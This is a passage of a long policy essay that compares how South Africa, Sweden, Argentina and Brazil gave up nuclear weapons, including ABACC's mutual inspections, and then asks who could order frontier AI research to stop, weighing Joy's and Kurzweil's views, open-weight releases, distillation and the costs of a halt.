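The arrangement's obvious weakness is that the two governments could agree to overlook each other's missing uranium. In the 1980s some American and European officials feared that Argentina and Brazil might build a bomb together. The four-party agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA reduces this risk because the IAEA also inspects the plants. It took effect in 1994 and covers all nuclear material in both countries, including material in plants they had built in secret.

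IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could do serious technical work. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, recalled that it took three years to persuade them.

### Why they created a separate agency

The experts who designed the accounting system had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. They were surprised when Menem and Collor announced in late 1990 that a new organization would do the inspections.

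Argentina and Brazil gave inspections to a joint agency, ABACC, mainly to keep small problems from turning into diplomatic ones. As the South African case showed, an enrichment plant's accounts can appear to be short of uranium even when nobody has taken any. If Brazilian government inspectors had found such a gap in Argentina, Brazil would in effect have been accusing its neighbor of hiding bomb material. ABACC can first investigate such a gap as a technical question, and both countries share responsibility for what it finds. The two governments did not want to go as far as the proposed SUDATOM, which would have admitted other countries, and they kept their national commissions.

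ABACC also acts as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared it to cotton wool between two crystals that keeps them from damaging each other. Brazil was particularly worried that foreign inspectors would learn how its centrifuges worked. It trusts ABACC's inspectors more to protect its secrets because they come only from Argentina and Brazil and are trained by their own countries' nuclear commissions.

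Inspectors can also work without seeing the centrifuges, as at Resende. This protects commercial secrets and reduces the risk that someone will steal a design that could help another country build a bomb.

### Joining the treaties, refusing the protocol

Brazil and Argentina originally saw mutual inspection as an alternative to the NPT. But once the IAEA was inspecting all their nuclear material, joining the NPT required little more of them. The Treaty of Tlatelolco came fully into force for both countries in 1994, and both had joined the NPT by 1998. Their cooperation allowed them to build trust in inspections before they joined.

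Argentina and Brazil still refuse an additional protocol, which is meant to help the IAEA find undeclared nuclear work. ABACC's routine inspections concentrate on declared material, so they would be less likely to discover another secret plant like the one Argentina built at Pilcaniyeu. This is a serious gap because both countries once built enrichment plants in secret.

Brazil argues that the protocol is too intrusive and places new demands on countries without nuclear weapons while others keep their arsenals. Its 2008 defense strategy rules out further nonproliferation commitments until the nuclear powers make real progress toward disarmament. Brazil also has secrets to protect at its enrichment plants and in its submarine project.

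Argentine officials and experts have been divided over whether to sign. Some think signing would increase foreign confidence in Argentina and encourage Brazil to follow. Others fear it would make ABACC unnecessary and deprive Argentina of its best view of Brazil's nuclear program. Spektor writes that Argentina would first have to withdraw from the four-party agreement, which makes signing alone difficult.

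Other countries have since given Argentina and Brazil less reason to accept the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, provisionally accepted the four-party agreement as a substitute for the protocol in sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States has also been willing to make exceptions. According to Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA ATÔMICA APROVA ACORDO NUCLEAR ENTRE ESTADOS UNIDOS E ARÁBIA SAUDITA*, the inspection terms of a planned American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia do not include the protocol, but in November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called them "very satisfactory".

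### ABACC today

ABACC still carries out more than a hundred inspections a year. *A verification cotton” between crystals*, published in 2025, describes it as fully operational and says it also inspects facilities connected with the Brazilian navy's propulsion program.

The two countries do not trust each other completely. In 2004 Brazil's science minister said the country should know how to build nuclear weapons, and he lost his job. According to a 2009 American diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks, Argentine officials had considered what to do in the unlikely event that Brazil left ABACC or became able to build a bomb. They said they would not build one themselves but would demonstrate Argentina's abilities with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

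That answer suggests that Argentina still took the possibility seriously but did not regard Brazil as a military threat. Inspections remain useful between friendly countries because they give Argentina a regular way to check what Brazil is doing when a Brazilian politician talks about the bomb.

### Why nobody has copied it

ABACC is still the only nuclear inspection agency run by two countries. Far more governments have preferred to join nuclear-weapon-free zones, which include 114 countries by Dunlap's count and generally require less of their members than a shared inspection agency does.

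In 2014 he discussed the question with Fernández Moreno and her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto. They thought ABACC had needed compatible nuclear accounting systems, trust between political and military leaders, and both sides' willingness to accept strict inspections. Peixoto believed parts of the model could work in the Middle East. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful, because in South America trust had grown first among engineers and technicians and only later among political leaders.

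Most other rivals are also less evenly matched. Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, while their respective rivals, Iran and South Korea, do not. The armed countries would have to give up their weapons or admit inspectors while keeping them, and their rivals would have nothing comparable to offer. South Korea has had a technical cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006, but North Korea has shown no interest in anything similar.

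Dunlap suggests that the model might suit India and Pakistan better because both have nuclear weapons. He argues that they must have needed a good deal of mutual confidence to coexist as nuclear powers for almost 25 years. Fear of retaliation explains their coexistence at least as well, and the two countries fought again in May 2025. Their inspectors would also have a different job from ABACC's inspectors, who confirm that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. India and Pakistan could agree to inspect each other's civilian power plants, but this would reveal little about each other's weapons.

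## What the four cases share and what other reversals show

None of the four conditions clearly held in all four countries. Only the features in the last two rows of the table apply to every country, and explanations of nuclear reversal usually leave them out.

| | South Africa | Sweden | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | Yes | Partly; parliament had to approve weapons | Mostly; one commission under the president | Weak; three armed services ran separate projects |
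| Regime change before the decision | No | No | Yes, seven years earlier | Yes, five years earlier |
| Security guarantee | No | Perhaps; an American intention that nobody announced | No | No |
| Bargain with a rival | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| State paid for the work | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Civil nuclear research continued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A condition can have caused a decision only if it came before the decision, and it was necessary only if the decision is hard to explain without it.

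Centralised control is most useful for explaining timing, because it makes a leader's decision easier to carry out, whether the leader wants to build or to stop. De Klerk could end South Africa's program with one order, and P. W. Botha had used the same powers to build the bombs. Divided authority made a bomb harder to build in Sweden and Brazil. No Swedish government could build one without a majority in parliament, and Brazil's air force would have needed uranium from the navy, which opposed weapons.

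Civilian rule came well before the agreement between Argentina and Brazil, and both countries went on enriching uranium in the meantime. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, points out that the two countries began their nuclear cooperation in 1980, when both were military dictatorships. She concludes that political freedom is neither necessary nor sufficient for such agreements. A change of leader fits the dates better, since de Klerk, Menem and Collor each took the decisive step within about a year and a half of entering office. But Sweden had the same prime minister for almost its entire program.

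South Africa, Brazil and Argentina gave up their programs without a security guarantee. Sweden had something like one in an American paper, but Erlander's doubts about the bomb began three years before that paper.

The agreement between Argentina and Brazil better explains why they accepted inspections than why they had no weapons. Neither president wanted a bomb by the time they signed it. Without the agreement, each country would probably still have gone without a bomb, but its neighbor could not have verified that.

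Four countries are too few to separate these causes, especially since Argentina and Brazil acted together. The comparison can show that none of the last three conditions is necessary, but not how much each of them helped.

### Who paid, and what each country kept

Private firms had a large stake only in Sweden, where they owned three-sevenths of AB Atomenergi. They had invested in nuclear power, and once light-water reactors became cheaper, they had little reason to defend the reactor type that suited the weapons plan. In all four countries, no private owner lost a profitable business when the weapons work ended, and the government saved money.

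Public agencies can defend their budgets as stubbornly as companies defend their profits. Solingen writes that Argentina's navy kept control of the nuclear program for more than 35 years, despite several attempts to cut it. But an agency gets its money from the government, so a president who controls the budget can weaken it. Some private businesses helped do this in Argentina, where advisers from large companies worked with Menem's government as it curbed the program's sensitive plants and planned to privatise nuclear activities.

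The work that had paying customers mostly survived. South Africa continued to sell medical isotopes, and Argentina continued to export research reactors. Weapons technology was harder to contain where individuals could profit from it. A. Q. Khan's network, for example, sold enrichment equipment abroad for more than a decade.

All four countries continued nuclear research after abandoning their weapons programs. Sweden built light-water power reactors, and Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment technology. Pelindaba, where South Africa had made the uranium for its bombs, was still the country's main nuclear research center in 2006, according to the Belfer Center's *Deproliferation Dynamics*.

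This made stopping much easier, because many scientists and engineers could stay in their profession, and governments kept the electricity, the exports and some of the prestige. For the arrangement to work, outsiders also had to be able to check the boundary between permitted and forbidden work. Fissile material made this possible, because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment without judging what a scientist intends to do with it.

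The drawback is that a country that keeps its nuclear science also keeps much of its ability to build a bomb. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) thinks that countries do seem to gain some power to deter others by being close to having a weapon. A government that stops short of a bomb may therefore keep part of what it wanted the bomb for. Nobody required these four governments to abandon nuclear science, so we cannot tell from their cases whether they would have agreed to do so.

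### The problem with studying only successes

South Africa, Sweden, Argentina and Brazil are grouped here because all four ended up without nuclear weapons, but choosing cases by their outcome makes it hard to tell what caused it. If ten governments started weapons programs, all under central control, and four gave up, someone who studied only those four would find central control every time, even though it was just as common among the six that continued. Actual programs come close to this example. Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, observes that heads of government often run such programs in secret and control them closely. Governments also paid for the programs that succeeded.

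Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb, and between them they had some version of every condition on the list.

Pakistan's program began in 1972 under a civilian leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. It continued under the general who overthrew him in 1977 and under the elected governments that followed from 1988. An elected prime minister ordered the country's first nuclear tests in 1998. Pakistan had joined American-led alliances in the 1950s but still sought a bomb. It also repeatedly proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, but India, which also faced China's nuclear weapons, refused.

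North Korea had central control and defense treaties with both China and the Soviet Union. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen notes that North Korea's nuclear ambitions began well before it had serious reason to fear losing Soviet protection. It even signed a regional bargain. In a joint declaration that took effect in 1992, North and South Korea promised not to make nuclear weapons and to allow inspections of each other's sites. The inspections never took place, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

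The conditions were arguably weaker in Pakistan and the two Koreas. Pakistan's army kept great power under civilian governments, whereas Argentina's had lost a war and much of its standing. The two Koreas had nothing like the decade of technical contacts that came before ABACC. A term like "regime change" therefore covers too much to predict an outcome. The outcome seems to depend on whether the change removes the people who want the bomb from power, and whether a bargain actually lets each side into the other's plants.

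Pakistan also faced a larger enemy it had fought in several wars, while Argentina and Brazil had much less to fear from each other. But danger alone does not explain which states build a bomb. Solingen lists Egypt, Jordan and Vietnam among the many weak states that faced conflict, had no foreign security guarantee and still did without nuclear weapons.

Another weakness of lists of reversals is that scholars disagree about which countries belong on them. The Belfer Center states that three times as many countries have started and stopped weapons programs as have acquired weapons. But Bleek counts at most seven countries that launched a program and stopped short of a bomb, so the larger figure probably includes many that explored a program without launching one. If Levite is right that many supposed weapons seekers never firmly wanted the bomb, a long list will also make whatever those countries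 had in common look effective at causing reversals.

### What the statistical studies found

Studies of many countries can compare governments that stopped with governments that went ahead. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, treated a weapons program as a process that can advance or reverse. They used a multistate model to estimate what makes a country more likely to move between stages, such as pursuing weapons and possessing them.

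Latency made both pursuit and reversal more likely. Mattiacci and Jones explain the second effect by arguing that latency makes a program easier to restart later. This explanation fits Argentina and Brazil better than Sweden, which gave up the reactors that would have supplied its plutonium.

The nonproliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the rules and inspections around it, discouraged countries from starting a program but made those that already had one less likely to stop. This may be because a government willing to start despite the rules wants the weapons more than most.

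#### Guarantees

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Narang, a political scientist, found that allies with more precise and institutionalized commitments from a nuclear power spent less on defense and were less likely to pursue a bomb.

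This can be true even though Solingen writes that guarantees "played no role" in the decisions of Argentina, Brazil or South Africa, because she asks whether a guarantee is necessary or sufficient, while Bleek and Lorber ask whether it changes the odds. The main effect of a guarantee may also be to keep a weapons program from ever starting, which a study of reversals would miss. But the United States may have made its firmest promises to governments that were already willing to do without a bomb, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

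Some protected countries have still tried to develop nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) describes how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way toward a bomb during the Cold War. Solingen adds that Japan made its critical nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its alliance with the United States was at its lowest point. She thinks too many causes pushed Japan in the same direction to credit any single one.

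Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, argues that when a security guarantee is very believable, allies may fear their protector will drag them into a nuclear war, and may respond by keeping their distance or building up their own forces. The more familiar problem is that allies doubt the guarantee. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* reports that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, spoke in 2023 of his country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. The Washington Declaration, a US-South Korean statement on deterrence issued later that year, calmed the debate but did not end it. Dalton (2026) finds similar talk in Tokyo, Warsaw and Washington of allies getting their own nuclear weapons.

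#### Sanctions and rewards

The political scientist Rupal Mehta studied countries with weapons programs statistically, then compared India, Iran and North Korea in detail. She concluded that governments are most likely to stop when they are threatened with sanctions and also receive an offer that lets them save face at home, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), a summary of her book. The possibility of a military attack makes them more willing to accept.

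Her findings only partly fit the four countries. The United States is not known to have threatened any of them with military force over its nuclear work. Sweden received cheap reactor fuel and missiles and faced no sanctions. South Africa faced sanctions for years but saw no believable reward for giving up the bomb alone. Argentina under Menem and Brazil under Collor fit best, since both presidents were trying to end foreign restrictions and expected trade and technology in return.

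Vivek Thangam, who reviewed the book favorably in Strategic Studies Quarterly, noted two weaknesses. First, Mehta's data record only whether sanctions existed, so travel bans on a few officials count the same as shutting a whole industry out of world trade. Second, fear of attack is one reason governments want nuclear weapons, so a threat of attack that ends a program may also have helped to start it.

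Petrovics (2018) tested each kind of foreign pressure or offer separately. Her dataset has 8,010 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. She looked at countries with active weapons programs, excluding the five NPT-recognised nuclear-weapon states, and measured whether their enrichment plants grew or shrank the following year. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of that outcome doubled.

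| Foreign policy toward the country | Odds ratio for shrinking | Odds ratio for growing |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic engagement | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| General sanctions | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear sanctions | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Use of force | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Sanctions aimed at the nuclear program coincided with growth more often than with cuts, as the American fuel cutoff did in South Africa. Diplomatic engagement coincided more often with cuts. But every policy in the table was associated with higher odds of change in both directions, which suggests that foreign governments tend to act when a program is already changing. The measure would also barely capture three of these four reversals, because Sweden had no enrichment plant to close, and Argentina and Brazil opened theirs to inspectors without dismantling them.

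*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) argues that coercion is expensive and fails more often than not, although it may discourage other countries from starting weapons programs. *Understanding Nuclear Restraint* (Jacob, 2023) examines Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and finds that sanctions sometimes played a significant part in ending a program, by limiting its resources or changing the government's motives. These results suggest that sanctions can help when a government already has other reasons to stop and believes that the sanctions will end if it does.

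### Economic interests and leaders' identities

In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite gives the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states, because it created a political climate that encouraged others to hold back. Hymans doubts that outside pressure can explain so much. By his count, only about a fifth of the states that could have built nuclear weapons have done so, and the gap between capable and nuclear-armed states was already wide before the nonproliferation regime gained much influence in the mid-1970s. American pressure was also fairly constant during the Cold War, as Solingen notes, so it cannot by itself explain why governments gave in to it at some times and not at others.

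Solingen's explanation is based on domestic economics. Leaders who want to open their economies depend on exporters, banks and foreign investors. A suspicious nuclear program puts loans, trade and technology at risk and strengthens the state agencies and protected industries that oppose their reforms, so these leaders have two reasons to give it up. Leaders who rely on protected industries, state employees and nationalist feeling lose less from isolation and can use a nuclear program to rally support. Solingen wrote in 1994 that none of the later countries that had considered a bomb had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition.

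Argentina and Brazil support Solingen's argument. Sarney, who stopped payments on Brazil's foreign debt in 1987, moved slowly on both economic reform and inspections, while Menem and Collor pushed ahead with both. South Africa also fits, since de Klerk wanted to end its isolation. Sweden offers little support because its economy depended on trade both when it was preparing for a bomb and when it gave up the idea. Solingen limits her theory to countries that faced the choice later, in a more integrated world economy.

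Timing is a harder problem for Solingen's theory. Argentina approved its secret enrichment plant in 1978, when the junta's economy minister was trying to open the economy. Solingen argues that the reformers were too weak to overcome the navy. That is plausible, but she then needs a way to measure a coalition's strength without looking at what happened to the nuclear program. She criticises theories based on military threats for much the same fault, because their supporters often decide how threatened a country was only after it has tested a bomb. India is also difficult to explain, because it had been opening its economy since 1991 when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, although under a nationalist government.

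Hymans emphasizes individual leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he argues that most leaders do not want the bomb because its consequences are so uncertain. The exceptions are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally in conflict with an outside enemy and at least its equal. The first belief produces fear and the second pride, and together they make the bomb feel necessary. Hymans tested the idea on France and India, which got the bomb, and Australia and Argentina, which abstained, to avoid choosing only cases with the same outcome.

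Hymans also tried to measure these beliefs by analysing how leaders described the outside world in major speeches. Among Australian prime ministers over thirty years, John Gorton stood out as an oppositional nationalist and was the only one who tried to get a bomb. But William McMahon scored in the same direction and worked to stop him. Hymans accepts that the method gives only one indicator. Knowing that a leader built a bomb also makes it easy to find fear and pride in his character.

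An explanation based on leaders fits South Africa, where Botha expected a nuclear explosion to bring quick American help and de Klerk saw no use for the weapons. It fits Sweden less well, because Erlander favored the bomb at first and changed his mind gradually, which looks more like weighing advantages than expressing an identity.

In Argentina, the two theories may explain different events. Hymans writes that the junta regarded the bomb as a "strategic absurdity", which would explain why there is no known order to build one. Solingen's account of Menem's economic program explains why Argentina refused full inspection for years and then accepted it, which the junta's view of the bomb does not explain.

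### What happened to Ukraine and Libya

Nobody has attacked South Africa, Sweden, Argentina or Brazil for lack of a bomb. Ukraine and Libya had a different experience.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022, while making what *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) describes as veiled nuclear threats.

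Hymans notes that Ukraine and the other Soviet successor states apart from Russia never had operational control of the weapons they inherited. Many people have concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons, but it would have had to take control of them or build replacements, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington and during an economic collapse. Ukraine gave up a chance of becoming a nuclear power, which is less than South Africa gave up. Still, Russia broke the promise Ukraine received in exchange.

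Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear program, which had centrifuge parts from Khan's network but was far from producing a bomb. In return, the United States lifted sanctions and restored relations. In 2011 NATO countries began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces, which were fighting an uprising. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The uprising had its own causes, and there is no evidence that the Americans were planning the war in 2003. But a government deciding whether to disarm will care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about what the Americans intended when they made the agreement.

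The American defense research group CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries after they limited their nuclear programs, citing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. If so, this has weakened the kind of offer that Mehta found most effective, since a reward does not persuade a government that expects to lose it. De Klerk did not have to rely on such a promise, because Cuban troops were already leaving Angola when he gave up the bombs and South Africa had no other enemy likely to invade.

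## AI research: who could order it to stop

The four governments gave up nuclear weapons but continued nuclear research. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further and asked researchers to give up lines of work that he considered too dangerous, including some that might lead to machines more intelligent than people. Companies were already doing most of this work, so it was unclear who could order it to stop.

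### What Joy asked researchers to give up

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, while a robot or an engineered organism might copy itself. He also expected these technologies to need no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group could do enormous damage with knowledge alone.

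He considered settling other planets and building defensive shields, and rejected both. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant holding back dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not list the research that should stop.

Joy mentioned none of the four countries, although de Klerk had revealed South Africa's bombs seven years earlier. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He also cited the treaties that banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. In his account, the United States realised that biological weapons would be hard to develop but easy for others to copy. This reasoning suits AI better than anything in the nuclear cases, because an AI model is very expensive to train and costs almost nothing to copy.

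In other ways the precedent is weak. The American biological program belonged to a government, which could close it as de Klerk closed South Africa's nuclear program. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly went on developing biological weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that the treaty has no international agency to carry out inspections.

Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from permitted research, online and in laboratories, and companies would want to protect their secrets. He suggested new legal protection for intellectual property so that companies could be more open. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath like the one doctors take, and to report colleagues who broke the rules even if doing so ended their own careers.

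He thought nuclear technology had been easier to control because its civilian and military uses were "reasonably separable" and radioactivity is easy to measure. The uses were less separable than he suggested, since the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But he was right about measurement. Inspectors of AI research would have nothing as easy to measure as uranium, except perhaps the chips it runs on.

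### Kurzweil's case for narrow limits

Joy's fears had grown out of a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000). Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He wrote that nanotechnology was "far from a single, centralized effort", because many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave it to the least responsible people, and be "economic suicide" for any company or country that obeyed. Max More, another critic, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

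Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which asked researchers not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment but let the rest of nanotechnology continue. Another safeguard would make self-copying machines get their copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that they could not multiply without permission.

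The nuclear cases support Kurzweil on this point, since all four governments gave up something narrow. But outsiders need to be able to recognise what a narrow ban covers. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no recognisable boundary between peaceful and harmful systems, because a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Some recent proposals avoid this problem by restricting how companies develop AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for several such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. It is meant to keep models from designing their own successors without human involvement. This is close to what Kurzweil had in mind, because companies would give up one dangerous process and keep the technology.

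### Many developers instead of one employer

The state employed all of the thousand or so people who worked on South Africa's bombs, and a single order from de Klerk was enough to end the program.

Nobody has the authority to order all AI research to stop. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. The leading American developers in late 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and China also has several strong companies. StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stopped, others could probably reach the same point within months.

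In Brazil, dividing the work among rival armed services made a bomb harder to build, because the air force could not make one without the navy's uranium. Each leading AI company has the staff, methods and computing power to train advanced models without help from its competitors, so dividing AI research among companies does not hold it back in the same way.

Developers can also learn from each other without permission. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, and a company can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

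Nuclear physics was once similarly spread out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the building of the first bomb, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in different countries to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace, in one of the reviewed works, found that his success was limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord, in another, points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the Manhattan Project, and concludes that similar security would not keep rival AI teams far behind.

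Szilard's campaign is a closer precedent for Joy's proposal than the four reversals are, because Szilard asked independent scientists to withhold knowledge. By the time South Africa or Brazil wanted a bomb, the basic physics was public, and other governments were trying to control fissile material instead.

### The few companies at the front

The number of developers matters less if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models. Only a few companies can train these models, and those companies are large enough for a government to find and regulate easily. Joy expected that dangerous technologies would not need large facilities, but the leading AI models need enormous data centers. Kurzweil's warning about underground research is less convincing for these models because a project of that size would be hard to hide.

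The chips for those data centers come from an even smaller group of suppliers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison but acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. It argues that this dominance is unlikely to last, because smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted chips to China and Chinese manufacturers have a strong reason to catch up. In 2024, according to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. The two governments could probably stop most of the largest training projects if they wanted to.

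American law does not clearly give the government the power to stop AI research. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block companies from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. A reader commented on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that no existing American statute mentions training runs or limits on what a model can do. A president might try emergency economic powers, or a Cold War law for directing industrial production, but nobody has used either to slow a technology. The comment is not a legal ruling, but Amodei's request for new legislation also suggests that existing powers are inadequate.

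AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when AI systems above a chosen level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction, and suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. A country could regulate its own companies without agreement from anyone else, just as South Africa gave up its bombs on its own. But South Africa only had to end its own program, while an American halt to AI development would leave Chinese companies free to continue.

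### Training can stop, but released models cannot come back

An order to stop would have different effects on models that nobody has trained yet and on those already in use. It would also matter how a company had released them:

| | Who could stop it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | The developer, or a government with authority over it | Rival projects and published methods |
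| A model that runs only on its developer's computers | The developer, by switching it off | Stolen copies, and models trained on its answers |
| An open-weight model | Nobody, once people have downloaded it | Every copy |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Joy foresaw the general problem when he wrote of dangerous ideas, "Once they are out, they are out." Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by training it a little more on harmful material.

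Inspectors could check whether any of South Africa's bomb uranium was missing, because the material could exist in only one place at a time. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

Companies are already releasing capable open-weight models. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, though one of those, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral had released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October.

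Stopping work on more advanced models could still limit what becomes freely available later. Companies that release open-weight models often follow methods that the leaders developed, and some train on the answers of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. The effect of a halt on these companies depends on how much they rely on this help. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, an American halt would slow Chinese companies more than their independence suggests, but if the other two are right, those companies would lose some speed and could still overtake the leaders that had stopped.

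The timing of a halt matters more in AI than it did in the nuclear programs. De Klerk could dismantle bombs that South Africa had owned for years. If a government waits until a dangerous model is freely available, it can prevent the next model but cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

### Who would pay for stopping

South Africa's whole program cost about $200 million by Stumpf's estimate, and ending it saved the state money.

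Stopping AI development would cost far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Not all of that is for AI, but every few hours the four companies would spend as much as South Africa's whole program cost. Investors also value AI companies for profits they have not yet made. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

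A halt would hurt shareholders first, including pension funds and employees who own stock. Lenders, chip makers and data center builders would lose business. All of them would have a reason to oppose an order to stop, and nobody who opposed ending the four nuclear programs had as much money at stake. Sweden came closest, but the private firms in its program could switch to a cheaper kind of reactor and stay in business.

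A narrower halt, only on training more powerful models, would be cheaper because companies could still sell their existing models and would save the cost of training. Much of their market value would probably still disappear, because investors have paid for growth that depends on better models.

Caution has already been a burden for AI companies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later cancelled a model, some customers promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety. An AI company that holds back can lose business to a less cautious competitor, whereas South Africa had no rival bomb maker that could profit from de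 Klerk's decision.

These figures leave out the harm that AI might do to people who own no shares in it. In theory, the law could make companies pay for that harm. Joy cited an argument by David Forrest, who wrote about regulating nanotechnology, that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the natural world. If developers were fully liable for that risk, it would never make sense for them to start. In practice, a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability alone gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules and add regulation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

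### What a new leader could end

De Klerk gave up South Africa's bombs within months of taking office, and the bomb designers had no other employer at home that would let them continue. The head of an AI company could cancel its projects just as quickly, but people who disagreed could leave and continue the work elsewhere. Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic.

Company leaders also depend on people who can remove them or refuse to follow them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, then agreed to bring him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it and had not tried to stop the company's research. But the episode showed that people with formal authority over an AI company may be unable to enforce their decisions when its employees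 can work elsewhere.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, so its directors have more legal room than most to accept a loss. But the promise depends on what Anthropic's own leaders believe, and they have invested a great deal of money and work in the belief that AI can be made safe. Amodei currently considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible.

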